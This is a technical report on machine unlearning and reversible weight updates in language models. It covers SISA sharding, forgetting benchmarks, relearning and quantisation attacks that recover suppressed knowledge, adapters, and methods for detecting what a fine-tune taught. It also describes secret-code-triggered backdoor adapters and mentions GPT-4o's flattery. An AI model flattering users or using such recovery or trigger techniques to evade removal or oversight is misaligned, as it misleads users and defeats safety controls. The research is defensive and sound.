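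OpenAI blocks a person's details only if it can verify that they relate uniquely to that person, so someone with a common name may get no help. A blocklist also leaves the weights unchanged, and the company has to keep the details in order to block them. The data leave the product only when OpenAI replaces the model with one trained without them. OpenAI retired GPT-3.5 in July 2024 and GPT-4 in April 2025, and Canada's federal privacy commissioner accepted this as ending the models' overbroad use of personal information. But the Alberta and British Columbia regulators found that OpenAI's models still depend on scraped data for which the company has no valid consent under their laws.

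### How to retrain less

Retraining from the beginning without the deleted data removes them exactly, but at the full cost of training. Bourtoule, Chandrasekaran and colleagues (2021), in *Machine Unlearning*, proposed a way to reduce the cost, which they called SISA, for sharded, isolated, sliced and aggregated:

1. The developer divides the training data into shards and puts each record in only one of them.
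2. A separate model learns from each shard and never sees the others.
3. Within a shard, the data enter training in slices, and the developer saves a checkpoint before adding each new one.
4. When a question comes in, all the models answer it and the software combines their answers, for example by majority vote.

To delete a record, the developer finds its shard, restores the checkpoint from before its slice and retrains that one model from there.

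With 20 equal shards, one deletion requires retraining at most a twentieth of the system. Dividing the shards into slices reduces the retraining a little further. Suppose each shard has ten slices, and each stage of training goes over all the slices added so far. The stages then take 1, 2, 3 and so on up to 10 units of computation, or 55 in total. Deleting a record from a random slice requires 38.5 units of retraining on average, which is 70% of the shard's training and 3.5% of the whole system's.

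The saving shrinks quickly when requests arrive together. If 20 randomly chosen people ask for deletion, the chance that a given shard contains none of them is (19/20)²⁰, or about 36%. On average, the requests therefore affect about 12.8 of the 20 shards, and the developer has to redo up to 64% of the training. A hundred requests would affect nearly all 20 shards. One person's request can affect as many shards if the developer scatters their messages at random, so it makes sense to keep everything from one user in one shard.

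In Bourtoule and colleagues' tests, SISA handled deletions 4.63 times as fast as full retraining on a set of shopping records and 2.45 times as fast on photos of house numbers. On ImageNet, a much harder image-recognition task, it was only 1.36 times as fast.

Sharding also lowers accuracy, because each of the 20 models learns from only 5% of the data. Voting makes up for part of this, and on easy tasks the loss is small. To keep the loss small on ImageNet, the researchers started from models already trained on other data. Accuracy presumably drops most on rare facts, since if only one record mentions a village, 19 of the 20 models get no data about it and can outvote the one that does. But SISA is good at confining the effects of malicious data, because an attacker whose data all go into one shard can corrupt only one vote in 20.

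SISA is a poor fit for large language models because their abilities depend on learning from a huge amount of text. If a provider split the text among twenty models, each would be weaker, and the provider would have to run all twenty for every answer. Cursor's Composer 2 has about a trillion weights, so twenty models of that size would have about 20 trillion. A provider could instead train one base model and apply SISA only to what the model later learns from users, but then SISA couldn't remove anything from the base model. The next section covers modules designed for removal, which develop this idea.

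### Changing the weights instead

Researchers have therefore tried to make language models unlearn data by editing their trained weights. Most methods use a forget set, which contains the text to remove, and a retain set, which represents everything the model should still know.

The simplest method is to train the model to raise its loss on the forget set instead of lowering it, as Jang, Yoon and colleagues (2022) did in *Knowledge Unlearning for Mitigating Privacy Risks in Language Models*. It is difficult to know when to stop. The loss on a sentence is −log p, where p is the probability the model gives it, so the loss grows without limit as p approaches zero. If training continues after the model has stopped producing the sentence, it keeps changing the weights and starts to damage unrelated abilities. Developers usually add ordinary training on the retain set to counteract this.

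Methods in a second family borrow from preference training such as DPO, and treat the text to forget as a rejected answer. Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2024) introduced the best known, in *Negative Preference Optimization*. It takes the same steps as the backwards method but multiplies each one by

W = 2ρ^β / (1 + ρ^β), where ρ = π_θ(y | x) / π_ref(y | x)

The symbols mean the same as in the voting experiments, with a copy from before the unlearning as the reference model. At the start ρ is 1, so W is 1 and the step has its full size. As the answer becomes less likely, W shrinks. With β at 0.1, W falls to about 0.02 once the answer is 10²⁰ times less likely than before. A 100-token answer reaches that point if each token becomes about 1.6 times less likely. The steps therefore become small once the model has largely stopped giving the answer, which does less damage to everything else the model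 has learned.

A third approach changes the model's internal representations, the numbers it computes between input and output. *The WMDP Benchmark* (Li, Pan and colleagues, 2024) describes one such method, RMU. When the model reads text on the unwanted subject, training pushes its representations in a fixed random direction, which disrupts the later stages of the computation. For other text, training keeps the representations close to the original model's. Li and colleagues designed RMU to remove dangerous knowledge of biology and similar fields, so it is better suited to removing a subject than one person's data.

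All these methods train the model to reduce some sign that it learned the data. None of them directly targets the weights the model would have had without the data, because finding those weights requires retraining.

### Scoring what a model has forgotten

To judge an unlearned model properly, researchers need to compare it with a version that was never trained on the data. *TOFU* (Maini, Feng and colleagues, 2024) made this practical by inventing 200 authors, with 20 questions and answers about each. The researchers trained a language model on all 4,000 pairs and then tried to make it forget 2, 10 or 20 of the authors. Because the authors are fictional, a model trained only on the remaining ones has no information about those to be forgotten, so it can serve as the reference.

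The forgetting score compares how strongly the unlearned model and the reference model favour wrong answers over right ones. For each question about a forgotten author, the researchers compute the ratio of the probability each model gives to false answers to the probability it gives to a true answer. They then use a Kolmogorov–Smirnov test to check whether the two models' ratios could have come from the same distribution. A high p-value means the test did not detect a difference. This is weaker evidence of forgetting when the forget set covers only two authors, because with 40 questions the test can miss a real difference.

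A second score measures what the model can still do. It is the harmonic mean of nine results from questions about the remaining invented authors, real authors and general facts. The harmonic mean is close to zero if any one result is, so good results in some areas can't make up for a collapse in another. None of the methods the researchers first tested did well on both scores.

*MUSE* (Shi, Lee and colleagues, 2024) tested eight unlearning methods on models with 7 billion weights, using real text from news articles and the Harry Potter books. It tested whether the model still repeated the text, answered questions about it, or revealed that it was in the training data. It also tested whether each method preserved the model's other abilities and could handle larger forget sets and successive deletion requests.

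Most of the methods reduced repetition and factual recall, but only one avoided serious leakage about what had been in the training data. A model can leak this by forgetting too much as well as too little. If it assigns a much lower probability to somebody's writing than to a stranger's, an outsider can guess that the provider tried to remove that person's writing. The methods also generally harmed the model's other abilities. They handled repeated deletion requests poorly, which is a serious problem for a product with many users because the requests will keep coming.

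### Getting the information back

A model that no longer answers a question may still contain the answer. To test for this, Deeb and Roger (2024), in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, took facts that an unlearning method was supposed to have removed, trained the model again on some of them, and checked whether it could answer questions about the rest. They chose facts that can't be inferred from one another. Training a model on Ana's birthday gives it no information about Ben's, so if it then gets Ben's right, the date must still have been in the weights. For information from a model's initial training, the extra training recovered 88% of the accuracy it had before unlearning.

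In a similar test of RMU, Łucki, Wei and colleagues (2024) reported in *An Adversarial Perspective on Machine Unlearning for AI Safety* that training on ten unrelated examples could restore most of the dangerous abilities RMU had suppressed. Ten unrelated examples can't teach a model virology, so this is strong evidence that the knowledge was still in the weights.

Removed information can return even when nobody is trying to recover it. To save memory, companies often quantise a model, which means storing each weight at lower precision. In *Catastrophic Failure of LLM Unlearning via Quantization*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024) tested unlearning methods that try to preserve a model's other abilities. At full precision, the models kept an average of 21% of the knowledge that was meant to be removed. Quantising them to 4 bits per weight raised that average to 83%.

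Rounding explains why. Suppose a weight was 0.42 and unlearning moved it to 0.44. If the lower-precision format can store only multiples of 0.1, both become 0.4 and the change disappears. Training on the retain set, which protects the model's other abilities, makes this more likely because it keeps the unlearned weights close to the original ones.

These results also matter legally, because the European test for anonymity depends on what people are reasonably likely to do to identify someone. If a developer publishes a model's weights, anyone can quantise them or train them further, and it would be hard to argue that nobody is reasonably likely to do so. A provider that serves a model only through its own website has a stronger case for that argument. In February 2026 French authorities invited organisations to try PANAME, a tool that tests whether somebody can extract personal data from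 a model or re-identify people, according to Gibson Dunn's *Europe* (2026). An audit with such a tool would be more convincing if it repeated the tests after quantisation and a little further training.

Deeb and Roger found that information from a model's initial training was harder to remove than information from a later round of training. Data from users usually arrive in a later round, so they may be easier to remove than a fact that was all over the web. *TOFU* also adds its invented authors in a later round, so it probably makes unlearning look more reliable than it is for knowledge from initial training.

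### Methods built to survive these tests

*Towards LLM Unlearning Resilient to Relearning Attacks* (Fan, Jia and colleagues, 2025) describes an unlearning method that makes models harder to retrain on the forgotten material. At each step, the method looks for a small shift in the weights that would bring the material back most strongly, then trains the model to keep forgetting even after that shift. The protection is designed for small shifts, but somebody with enough data and time can move the weights further.

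*Distillation Robustifies Unlearning* (Lee, Foote and colleagues, 2025) tests a much more thorough approach. The researchers first suppress the unwanted knowledge with an ordinary unlearning method. They then add random noise to the weights of a copy of the model and train the copy to imitate the suppressed model's outputs. The copy relearns the abilities that appear in those outputs but not the suppressed knowledge. With enough noise, it resisted further training to restore that knowledge about as well as a model retrained from scratch without the data, and the process took 60–80% as much computing as retraining.

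That is the most encouraging of these results, but the compute needed for robust removal approached that of full retraining, so no provider would do it for each request. It could make sense a few times a year for a large batch of requests, which is roughly how the CNIL suggests handling them.

*Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) shows how a model behaves when it never learned the information. The researchers filtered text relevant to biological weapons out of the training data for models with 6.9 billion weights. The models then withstood up to 10,000 steps of further training on 300 million tokens of such text. By comparison, ten examples undid RMU, which suggests that common unlearning methods are far from fully removing information. But developers must know what to filter before training, so filtering doesn't help someone who changes their mind after the model has learned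 from their data.

### Removal from a model that keeps learning

In most of this research, the data to remove were the last thing the model learned, or the model stopped learning afterwards. A system like Composer continues to train, and the deleted data affect every update that follows. In the one-weight example, half of user A's original push remained after user B's step. The general rule for a model with one weight is

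remaining push = original push × (1 − ηh₁) × (1 − ηh₂) × …

with one factor for each later step. Here η is the step size and h is the curvature, which measures how quickly the slope of the error changes as the weight moves. In that example η was 0.5 and h was x², or 1, so B's step multiplied A's push by 0.5. If B and everyone after B had supplied x = 0.2, h would be 0.04 and each step would multiply the push by 0.98. About a quarter of it would still be there after 67 steps. Waiting for later training to wash out somebody's data is therefore not a dependable way to delete them.

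In a model with many weights, h becomes a table with a row and a column for every weight. For Composer 2, that would be about 10²⁴ entries, far too many to compute or store. The rule is also only an approximation for such a model. Influence functions estimate one example's effect without the full table, and the CNIL mentions them as a promising line of research. For now, it doesn't think a developer can generally identify the weights that correspond to one person.

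Even an accurate calculation of this kind would miss one user's indirect influence on other users' feedback in a live product like Composer. The developer may also have trained another model on the original model's answers, as OpenAI did when mentions of goblins spread from one model to the next. To remove the data completely, the developer would have to trace any such models too. The order against Everalbum seems to have covered this case, since a model trained on another model's outputs is plausibly developed "in part" from the same photos.

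SISA's guarantee can also fail when deletion requests depend on the model's output. Gupta, Jung and colleagues (2021) pointed out in *Adaptive Machine Unlearning* that the standard proofs assume people decide what to delete without looking at the model. In a real product, someone may ask for deletion because the model repeated something about them. Which records are deleted then depends on what the model learned from them, and the remaining models can carry a trace of that dependence.

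Old checkpoints cause a more practical problem. If a woman's feedback went into a Composer checkpoint 60 releases ago, every version since has learned from it, directly or through its predecessor. Removing her data from the current version doesn't change the earlier ones. As long as the provider keeps those versions, it also keeps whatever they absorbed about her, and a rollback would put that back into use. This is much like deleting a ChatGPT memory but keeping the chat it came from.

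Destroying every affected checkpoint would soon leave nothing to roll back to. If 10,000 people contribute to each release and one in a thousand later asks for deletion, each checkpoint will have an average of ten contributors who asked, and it will also have inherited data from others through earlier versions. The provider could delete all checkpoints after 30 days, the period in which OpenAI promises to erase deleted chats. But the version of GPT-4o that OpenAI restored in April 2025 was about a month old, so this limit might have ruled it out. The provider could instead keep a list of deletion requests and reapply them to any version it restores, but this works only if it has a removal method it trusts.

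Keeping both the old and new versions of a model can also make a deletion less private. *Unlearned but Not Forgotten* (Wu, Pang and colleagues, 2025) shows that somebody who can query both the original model and one retrained without the deleted data can use the differences to help work out what was removed. In some tests, using both versions doubled the success rate of extracting the deleted text. This worked even though the removal was exact, because the old version was still available. A provider can't recall old weights it has published. The CNIL suggests contracts that oblige customers to use only a regularly updated model, which should work with businesses that have signed one but not with anonymous people who have downloaded the weights.

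Retired models and datasets need the same attention. OpenAI told the Canadian regulators that it keeps retired training datasets as a historical benchmark and no longer uses them to develop models. In May 2026 it promised to report within six months on the controls that enforce this restriction for future datasets. It also promised to keep honouring people's rights over any personal data in them, as the law requires.

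## Weight changes kept in separate, removable parts

Unlearning is hard because training mixes one person's data with everything else in the model. A developer can avoid this by training a separate adapter instead, which can be detached to restore the original model exactly. This works very well with one adapter at a time, but much of the difficulty returns when there are many adapters, or when a provider combines them so that users benefit from training on each other's data.

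### A small matrix beside a large one

Most of a language model's weights are in matrices, which are large tables of numbers. A matrix W₀ turns a list of incoming numbers, x, into a list of outgoing ones, W₀x. The most common kind of adapter, LoRA (low-rank adaptation), keeps W₀ fixed and adds the product of two thin matrices, B and A:

W = W₀ + BA

Suppose W₀ has 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, or about 16.8 million weights, and the adapter has a rank of 8. Then A has 8 rows and 4,096 columns, and B has 4,096 rows and 8 columns. Together they contain 2 × 8 × 4,096 = 65,536 numbers, or 0.39% as many as W₀. Matrix A reduces the 4,096 incoming numbers to 8, and B expands those 8 back to 4,096. The low rank keeps the adapter small but also limits how many different changes the adapter can make at once.

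Training changes only A and B. To undo it, the developer stops adding BA, and W₀ is still there, exactly as it was.

Konduru (2026), in *On the Structural Limitations of Weight-Based Neural Adaptation*, presents this as a general principle under the name RLAE (Runtime Low-Rank Adaptive Environments). The self-published paper scores reversal with a "recoverability factor":

RF = 1 − D(original, restored) / D(original, adapted)

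D measures how far apart two models' output probabilities are, so a complete return to the original model scores 1. Removing a separate module scored 1, and changing the weights directly scored 0.

The comparison is uneven because the models whose weights were changed directly had no checkpoint to return to, while the others kept their original weights by design. With a checkpoint, the directly changed models would also have scored 1. OpenAI restored GPT-4o by returning to a checkpoint, without any adapter.

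Some of the numbers also look wrong. The recoverability of direct weight changes is 0 in the main results but 10% to 40% in a later table. One value of the Jensen–Shannon divergence is 9.63, although Konduru notes that this measure can't exceed log 2, or about 0.69. The central claim is still true, since it follows from the formula W₀ + BA. But Konduru didn't test several modules at once, so the paper gives no evidence about removing one lesson and keeping the others.

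### One adapter for each user or company

A provider can serve many adapters on one base model. For a request from user u, the server computes

W₀x + B_u(A_u x)

The first term takes 16.8 million multiplications but uses the same weights for everyone, and the second takes only 65,536. Adapters therefore keep most of the efficiency of shared weights. Apple already serves a fixed, compressed base model with swappable adapters, as *In-Cell Learning* notes.

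Storing a separate adapter for each user is also manageable. If a model has 200 matrices of this size, one user's adapter contains 13.1 million numbers and takes about 26 megabytes at two bytes each. A separate copy of the matrices would take 6.7 gigabytes. A million users would therefore need about 26 terabytes for adapters, compared with 6,700 terabytes for full copies.

A lesson in one user's adapter can affect only the sessions where the software attaches that adapter. As with a memory store filtered by owner, this limit depends on the software identifying the user correctly. If 200 employees share a company's adapter, one employee's mistake can affect the other 199 but not other companies. Cursor was exploring versions of Composer for particular organisations, which could work this way.

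An adapter confines a lesson to one user, but the lesson can still change any behaviour that user sees, because the adapter affects every answer they receive. Suppose Ana's adapter has learned from 300 corrections and one of them was wrong. The provider can't remove only the wrong one, because all 300 share the same 13.1 million numbers, and detaching the adapter would lose the other 299 too.

The provider could, though, train a new adapter for her on the 299 good corrections. This follows the idea behind SISA, with one shard per person, and takes far less compute than retraining a whole model. But the provider would have to keep her corrections, and she may have asked it not to. The provider could also give her a new adapter every month, so that removing a mistake from March loses only what she taught the model in March. Several adapters would then be active together, and they can affect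 one another.

### How separate parts become mixed

A provider can merge an adapter by computing W₀ + BA once and storing the result as the model's new weights, which avoids the extra calculation on every request. If it keeps A and B, it can later recover W₀ by subtracting BA, apart from small rounding errors. But if it has since trained the merged model on something else, subtraction fails as it did in the one-weight example.

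Storing the later lesson in its own adapter doesn't necessarily help. In that example, user A's lesson moved the weight from 0 to 1, and user B then taught the model that x = 1 should give 0. Suppose each lesson goes into a separate adapter instead.

| How the provider trains B's adapter | A's adapter | B's adapter | Weight with both attached | Weight after detaching A's |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| With A's adapter attached | +1 | −0.5 | 0.5 | −0.5 |
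| On the base model alone | +1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |

A model that had learned only from B would have a weight of 0, so removal works only in the second case, where the adapters are trained independently. But adapters trained this way can't adjust to each other, so with both attached, B gets a worse answer than in the first case, 1 instead of 0.5.

Averaging raises similar problems. A provider might average several users' adapters so that everybody benefits from what each one learned. If it averages the products B₁A₁ and B₂A₂ and keeps the originals, it can leave one user out and compute the average again. If it averages the As and Bs separately, the result is

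¼(B₁A₁ + B₁A₂ + B₂A₁ + B₂A₂)

and the two middle terms don't belong to either user alone. In both cases, recomputing stops being enough once people have trained new adapters on top of the average.

Replacing the base model can stop an adapter from working properly, because an adapter is a correction to particular weights. If user A's adapter adds 1 to a base weight of 0, and the new base model already has a weight of 1, the total becomes 2 instead of 1. An adapter may still work after a small change to the base, but after a large one the provider would probably have to retrain it on the user's data. If the new matrices have different dimensions, the old adapter won't fit. Combining personal adapters with a base model that changes every five hours, as Composer did, would take a lot of testing and retraining.

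### Twenty facts, one after another

In *Can a Language Model Continually Learn Facts in its Weights?*, O'Neill, Kirkby and colleagues (2026) tested how repeated merging affects facts a model learned earlier. They invented facts that mostly contradict ordinary knowledge, such as a metal called Zorvathine that melts when cooled below −10 °C. In the main experiment, they taught twenty of these to Qwen3-4B, an open model with 4 billion weights. For each fact, they trained a new rank-16 adapter and merged it into the model before the next fact. After the twentieth, they asked the model about the first nineteen.

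The training text strongly affected recall of earlier facts. When every lesson repeated one statement in two formats, the model answered 1% of the questions about earlier facts correctly. When every lesson used 24 varied examples, including rewordings, questions with answers and consequences of the fact, it answered 46% correctly. With a second set of invented facts, the scores were 3% and 37%.

O'Neill and colleagues then checked whether a fact survives because of how the model learned it or because of the training that came afterwards. They taught the model one fact, then ten others, and varied the training on the first fact separately from the training on the later ones. They repeated this for 24 starting facts.

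| Training for the first fact | Correct after ten repetitive lessons | Correct after ten varied lessons |
|---|---|---|
| Repeated statement | 9.0% | 47.8% |
| Varied examples | 7.8% | 44.2% |

The training for the first fact hardly mattered. In a product that merges everyone's lessons, whether the model remembers what one person taught it may depend mainly on how the provider later trains it on other people's lessons. O'Neill and colleagues caution that repeating one sentence changed the weights more than the varied examples did, so the size of the updates may explain part of the effect.

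Forgetting a fact is also different from removing it. After the repetitive training, the model failed every question about an earlier fact in 54 cases. In the median case, the log-probability it gave to a sentence stating that fact retained 69% of the increase from the original lesson. In 225 of the 327 wrong answers, the model gave content from a later fact. The earlier lesson had apparently left a trace that the newer ones kept out of the model's answers. This is weaker evidence than the retraining tests on unlearned models, because the measure used only one sentence per fact and the researchers didn't show that anybody could extract the forgotten facts.

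The researchers also tried keeping all twenty adapters separate and active, without merging any. In one version, a penalty during training pushed each new adapter to respond to different input features than the earlier ones did. On questions that required applying a fact or combining it with other knowledge, the model scored 46.7% with the penalty and 44.4% without. Merged adapters scored 45.6%, so storing the lessons separately gave no clear protection against interference.

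Separate storage might still have made removal easier, but the researchers didn't detach any of the adapters. They had trained each adapter with all the earlier ones active, as in the first row of the one-weight table, so detaching the third would probably have disturbed the seventeen that came after it. A proper test would detach one adapter and compare the resulting model with one that had learned only the other nineteen facts.

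Twenty lessons also made the model worse at unrelated tasks. Even with varied examples, its score on 100 questions about mathematics, general knowledge and following a format fell from 81.0% to 62.3%. Repairing that damage after merging would require a rollback, which would also remove all twenty facts.

### Updates smaller than a rounding step

Quantising a model can bring back knowledge that unlearning had suppressed, because rounding erases small changes to the weights. *In-Cell Learning* uses the same effect to make updates reversible. The method starts from a model that its developer has already compressed and released, and keeps every later change small enough that rounding would erase it.

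Suppose the compressed file can store only multiples of 0.1 and one of its weights is 0.4. Anything between 0.35 and 0.45 rounds to 0.4, and the paper calls this interval a cell. A new lesson may move the weight that the running model uses anywhere inside the cell, but the released file still says 0.4. The lesson itself goes into a separate file:

weight in use = stored weight + M × tanh(s × adapter value)

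M is the distance from the stored weight to the nearer edge of the cell, minus a small safety margin. The function tanh turns any number into one between −1 and 1, and s controls how quickly it approaches those limits. Training the adapter therefore can't push the weight past the edge.

The operator returns to the released model by deleting the separate file. Anyone with the released file can also round the weights in use and confirm that they match it. This check shows only that the changes are small enough to round away, so an update full of deliberately false facts would also pass. The released file for a model with 27 billion weights is about 12.2 gigabytes, and update files for models of roughly that size took up 0.1 to 0.4 gigabytes.

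With this method, too, a second lesson can depend on the first. If the first lesson moved the weight in use from 0.4 to 0.43, the second starts from 0.43 and can move it only 0.02 further before it reaches the nearer edge. On a model with 1.7 billion weights, each lesson left 78% to 85% of the remaining room. Deleting all the lessons still restores the release, but subtracting only the first would leave a second lesson that the model had learned with the first in place.

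The rise in retention from 19.3% to 84.8%, mentioned earlier, comes from a test on this smaller model, which learned six sets of 500 invented facts. For each later set, half of the training material came from earlier sets. That left less capacity for new facts, and the model's recall of the second set, measured just after learning it, fell from 45.8% to 38.1%. After all six sets, the model recalled 31.0% of the 3,000 facts, compared with 61.2% for a model trained on all of them at once. One weight out of 1.4 billion also moved outside its cell, so the match with the released file was not exact. A gentler setting avoided this and kept 82.4% of the first set, but the model recalled only about half as much overall.

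When little room is left, the operator can round the weights in use into a new compressed file and start again with an empty update. This merges the old update into the stored weights, so it can no longer be removed separately. In a run with an 8-billion-weight model, the researchers did this after the second and fourth of six sets, changing about a third of the stored values each time. At the end, the model retained at least 94% of what it had first learned from each earlier set. But its score on HellaSwag, a test of choosing the most plausible ending for a short passage, fell from 67.7% to 54.0%.

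Most of that loss, 8.2 points, came after the first set. The operator could then have recovered the original score by deleting the update. After the second rounding, the new compressed file scored 54.3% with no update attached, so the damage was in the base model and the operator could undo it only by going back to the original release.

The researchers also ran the six sets without the cell limits, and the HellaSwag score fell by 14.5 points, compared with 13.7 with the limits. Keeping each change small did almost nothing to protect this unrelated ability. The limits did keep the changes exactly reversible until the first rounding, whereas the run without them moved 29% of the weights out of their cells. These are single runs on 600 questions per test, with a standard error of about 2 points, so the difference between the two drops means little.

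### Changing a few slots of a memory layer

Sparse memory finetuning is meant to keep lessons separate inside the model itself. It requires a model with a memory layer, which contains a large table of slots. Each slot has a key and a value, both lists of numbers. When the model processes text, the layer compares the input with the keys, selects the few slots that match best and adds a weighted mix of their values to the computation. To teach the model a fact, the developer changes only the slots that the model uses heavily for text about that fact and rarely for other text. Most questions don't use those slots, so the change should do less harm to the model's other answers.

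A developer can remove a lesson by saving the old values of the slots it changes and writing them back later, but this also erases any later lesson's changes to the same slots. The layer chooses slots by subject, so two lessons about the same hospital will probably share many more slots than they would by chance. If each lesson changed 500 slots out of a million, chosen at random, two lessons would share 0.25 slots on average, and removing one would have little effect on the other.

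Low forgetting would not show that a lesson can be removed. Other lessons may survive because they rarely use the changed slots, while those slots still mix together everything the model learned about one subject. To test removal, researchers would have to restore one lesson's slots to their earlier values after many later lessons, including related ones, and compare the result with a model that never had the lesson.

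### What separate learning gives up

*In-Cell Learning* also tested what happens when several organisations add knowledge to one model. The researchers split a collection of real facts by subject between two writers, one teaching the model medicine and the other everything else. Each writer trained a separate update that could use half the room in every cell. The training also discouraged each update from changing the model's behaviour on unrelated text.

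With both updates attached, the model recalled 86.6% of the facts, compared with an average of 92.9% when each writer's update was attached alone. The operator could withdraw either update exactly. With four writers, recall fell to 50.7%, and the worst-off writer kept only 2.6%. With eight writers it was 2.4%.

The alternative was for the writers to learn together, much as Gboard's phones did. Each writer trained an update for a while, the researchers averaged the updates into the shared model, and everyone continued from the result. If averaging damaged a writer's facts, that writer could repair them in the next round. After six rounds with four writers, the model recalled 77.7% of the facts, and the worst-off writer kept 70.4%. Learning together preserved far more knowledge overall and much more of what the smaller contributors had taught the model, but the operator could no longer withdraw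 one writer's contribution. With eight writers, recall reached only 27.2%, and at least one writer kept nothing.

Updates that share no weights can still interfere with each other. In another test, two writers with similar invented facts trained entirely different layers. Recall averaged 37.0% when each update was attached separately, but fell to 19.2% with both attached. The operator could still remove either update cleanly, because neither writer had trained on top of the other.

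The best argument for shared updates is that they let a product learn from far more experience than any one user has. If a coding model makes a particular mistake once a year for each user, one person's adapter gets almost no chance to learn from it, but a million users would encounter it about 2,700 times a day. Cursor trained Tab on at least 25 million requests per checkpoint, and a programmer making 500 requests a day would need about 137 years to produce that many. Shared updates also help people who haven't taught the model anything, such as new customers.

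A single separate update trains quickly, but the total training time grows with the number of users. Teaching 1,000 facts to the 1.7-billion-weight model through a bounded adapter took 12.0 minutes, compared with 20.1 minutes for training all the main weights. At that rate, training one adapter for each of a million users would take 200,000 hours of machine time, while a shared update runs only once. The research version of *In-Cell Learning* also takes about twice as long as the base model to answer because of how the researchers implemented it, though better software might fix this.

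Small updates aren't necessarily bad at learning. In the same comparison, the model recalled 66.7% of the facts with the adapter and 59.3% with full training. Results varied enough between runs that this difference could be chance, and the two methods rehearsed different amounts of general text. The comparison also tested facts, whereas Cursor's users were mostly teaching skills to Composer. *In-Cell Learning* names skills as its largest open question.

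Most products would probably do best with both adapters and updates to the shared weights. A person's writing style or a company's internal terms are useful to few others, so they fit well in an adapter. A fix for a common programming error belongs in the shared weights, preferably after many unconnected users have run into the error. This split would keep the shared model free of much of what people are likely to want removed. It wouldn't keep out a harmful habit that many users liked, such as GPT-4o's flattery, because the habit would look like a lesson worth sharing.

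## Reading what a weight update has taught a model

An operator can detach an adapter without knowing what the model learned from it, but before releasing new weights to everyone, the operator needs to know how they will change the model's behaviour. Since 2025, researchers have developed methods for finding this out that work fairly well when an update teaches one thing, but much less well when it teaches many things at once, as training on a large user base does.

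### Why a list of changed weights isn't enough

Suppose a model has two weights, u and v, and computes v × u × x. If u is 2 and v is 3, the output is 6x. An update that swaps the two values changes both weights a lot but leaves the output at 6x. A smaller update that moves only u, from 2 to 2.1, changes the output to 6.3x. The effect of changing one weight depends on the others, and a language model has billions of weights. *Learning to Interpret Weight Differences in Language Models* (Goel, Kim and colleagues, 2025) therefore describes weight changes as not generally interpretable.

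An operator can instead examine the data the model learned from, its answers before and after the update, or the numbers it computes while producing an answer. Most of the research is on fine-tuning, which is training a finished model further on a smaller set of examples.

### Comparing answers before and after

Ordinary tests cover only the faults that somebody has thought of, which is partly why OpenAI missed GPT-4o's flattery. In *Simple LLM Baselines are Competitive for Model Diffing*, Kempf, Schrodi and colleagues (2026) looked for differences that nobody had specified in advance. They gave two versions of a model the same 1,000 prompts from real chatbot conversations. A language model described how each pair of answers differed, software grouped similar descriptions, and a language model summarised each group as a claim about one of the versions. The researchers then checked the claims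 on 500 other prompts.

The method found undocumented changes between two versions of Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite. For example, the share of answers containing tables rose from 0.7% to 13.9%. It also found that a model trained on risky financial advice gave more harmful advice than the original. That claim applied to only 3.4% of the prompts, but it correctly identified the model every time it applied.

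The method didn't reveal that one model had been trained to assume the user was a woman, although the researchers did learn that its answers were shorter and less detailed. Few of the prompts gave the model a reason to show the assumption, and it rarely did even on those. Comparing answers can't reveal a habit that doesn't appear in them, so this approach could easily miss a fault that affects only a few users.

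### Comparing the numbers inside

As a model processes text, each layer passes a list of numbers, called activations, to the next. Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, compared activations before and after fine-tuning:

1. They ran both models on 10,000 passages of ordinary web text that had nothing to do with the fine-tuning.
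2. At a middle layer, they subtracted the old model's activations from the new model's for each of the first five tokens, then averaged the differences over all the passages.
3. They inserted an average difference into a prompt that asks the model to repeat a word, and recorded which words it produced.
4. They added a multiple of the difference to the new model's activations while it wrote, and read the result.

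For a model that had learned false facts about baking cakes, the third step produced words such as "culinary". In the fourth step, a request for a joke produced text about a cake-baking method.

The researchers tested whether GPT-5 could work out what 33 models, each with 1 to 32 billion weights and fine-tuned for a known purpose, had learned. When it had the results of these steps and could put five prompts to both versions of a model, GPT-5 identified at least the broad purpose for 91% of the models. With 50 prompts and no information about activations, it did so for 39%. It was less successful at identifying details, scoring at least 4 out of 5 for only 30% of the models even with the activation results.

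Minder and colleagues think the traces are a form of overfitting. If every training example is about cakes, a model can reduce its error by making cake-related output more likely whatever the text is about. Mixing unrelated text into the training data removed most of the trace, and even one unrelated example for every ten about the subject made a large difference. With equal amounts of each, GPT-5's average grade no longer exceeded 2, the grade for finding only the broad subject. Fine-tuning on the varied conversations used to make a chatbot left few or no traces.

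But a burst of narrow training was still visible when the comparison also covered the much larger change from a raw language model to a chatbot. So an operator might be able to detect a batch of training on one subject among many other updates, as long as the batch was separate.

Kocher, West and colleagues (2026), in *Diff Mining*, found a method that copes better with mixed data. It compares the scores that the two models give to each possible next token. For a token v after some text x, the difference is

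Δ = score of v in the new model − score of v in the old model

With the suggested settings, the software does this at 30 positions in each of 1,000 passages. At each position it lists the 100 tokens whose scores rose most, then ranks tokens by how many of the 30,000 lists include them. A token can rank highly even if the model never writes it, so the method can detect a tendency before it shows up in answers.

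This method found more relevant words than Minder and colleagues' method at every mixture tested, up to two unrelated examples for each one on the subject. A second version groups tokens whose scores tend to rise together. When a model had learned false facts about both cakes and code comments, this version mostly separated the two subjects, although "Cake" also appeared among the coding words.

Even in the most diluted mixture, a third of the data was about one subject. Poisoned examples can affect a model when they make up a much smaller share of the data, and the mixing experiments are no evidence that either method would detect them.

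### Asking the model what it learned

Goel and colleagues trained an adapter that gets a model to describe its own weight changes:

1. They made 4,760 small adapters, each of which taught a model to mention a particular topic, such as American basketball, but only if the user's message began with a secret code.
2. They attached 4,660 of these to the model one at a time, together with a second adapter, and asked "What topic were you trained on?" Training changed only the second adapter, which learned to make the model name the right topic.
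3. They tested the second adapter on the remaining 100.

A language model scored the answers from 1 to 5. For comparison, the researchers asked each altered model 20 ordinary questions, with and without the secret code, and had another language model guess the topic from the replies.

| Base model | Guess from 20 questions | Guess from 20 questions with the code | Description using the second adapter |
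|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 1.38 | 4.73 | 4.76 |
| Gemma3-4B | 1.55 | 4.62 | 4.82 |

The second adapter did about as well as an investigator who already knew the code. The researchers report that training all 4,760 small adapters for Qwen3-4B cost about $77 in computing time, not counting data production.

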